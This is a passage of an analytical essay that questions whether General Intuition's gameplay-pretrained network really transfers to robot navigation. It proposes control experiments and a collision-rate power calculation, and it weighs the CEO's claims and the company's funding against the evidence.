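At 15 actions per second, the rate in the DROID robot recordings, eight minutes of data would amount to only 7,200 pairs of images and actions. That could be enough to learn how the network's outputs correspond to the robot's movements, but probably not enough to learn to recognise furniture and people from scratch.

The company collected the eight minutes of fine-tuning data on the street, not in the office. The robot can't have learned what the office looks like from that data, so its ability to get around there must have come largely from earlier training. This fits the company's explanation that games teach a network about space and movement, but a network trained on ordinary video or photographs might recognise an office just as well.

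To separate these explanations, the company would have to take the same network without the gameplay pretraining, fine-tune it on the same eight minutes, and test it on a walk through the same office. A second comparison should use a network pretrained on ordinary video. A simple program that turns away from nearby obstacles would also be a useful comparison, because exploring an office is not a demanding task and robot vacuum cleaners already wander around rooms.

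How much the test shows also depends on what the network controlled. Four-legged robots commonly come with software that handles balance and leg movements, so a person can drive them with a game controller. If General Intuition's robot worked this way, the network chose only a direction and a speed, much as a player steers a character. That would still be useful, and it is close to what the SIMA Team proposed for its own agent. But it would be evidence about navigating a room, not about walking, let alone gripping a mug.

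A proper test would take less time than the *Fortnite*-like demonstration. Suppose the robot hits something $\lambda_0$ times per hour without gameplay pretraining and $\lambda_1$ times per hour with it. If collisions happen independently, the number of hours each network has to walk for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference is roughly

$$t = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1)}{(\lambda_0 - \lambda_1)^2}.$$

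If pretraining cut collisions from 12 to 6 per hour, $t$ would be about four hours. These rates are invented, but a company whose robot already walks around its office could measure the real ones in an afternoon. The test would also have to record how far the robot walks, because a robot can have fewer collisions simply by moving less.

The company's chief executive, Pim de Witte, said in GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* that the move to real robots had gone much faster than expected, but gave no such figures. Asked how games help, de Witte argued that moving a mouse to look around simulates eye movement, which is hard to record in everyday life. This is a reasonable argument for pretraining a robot that has to decide where to look. It applies less well to a robot with one fixed camera, which can look around only by turning its body.

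The interviewer also asked whether the clips are a skewed sample, since people mostly upload their victories. De Witte dismissed the objection, saying that the company has access to many kinds of data and that starting with a very large dataset is better than starting with a small one. The concern still seems relevant for robots, because a policy trained mostly on successful play may be unable to recover from its own mistakes. Shin and colleagues' small *Doom* player had this problem.

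General Intuition's rising valuation adds little to the evidence that gameplay transfers to robots. The company completed a $320 million funding round in January 2026 and announced it in June, at a valuation of $2.3 billion. In September it raised another $220 million at a valuation of $6.2 billion, bringing its total funding to more than $650 million, as Takahashi reports. The investors may have seen unpublished test results, but they may also be paying for the clips, which could be valuable for making games or game-playing agents even if they never help a robot.

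By September, the company had begun making its models available to others, so outside researchers may soon be able to compare them with models that had no gameplay training. The results would be harder to interpret than D2E's, because both networks in D2E started from the same weights.

It may also become harder to tell how much of any benefit comes from games. GamesBeat describes a new General Intuition platform called Nerve, which pays people to play games and to operate robots remotely, both in simulation and in the real world. Once a model has trained on both gameplay and robot data, a good result on a robot could come from the robot data. The company would need to train one version with the gameplay and one without it to show how much the games helped.
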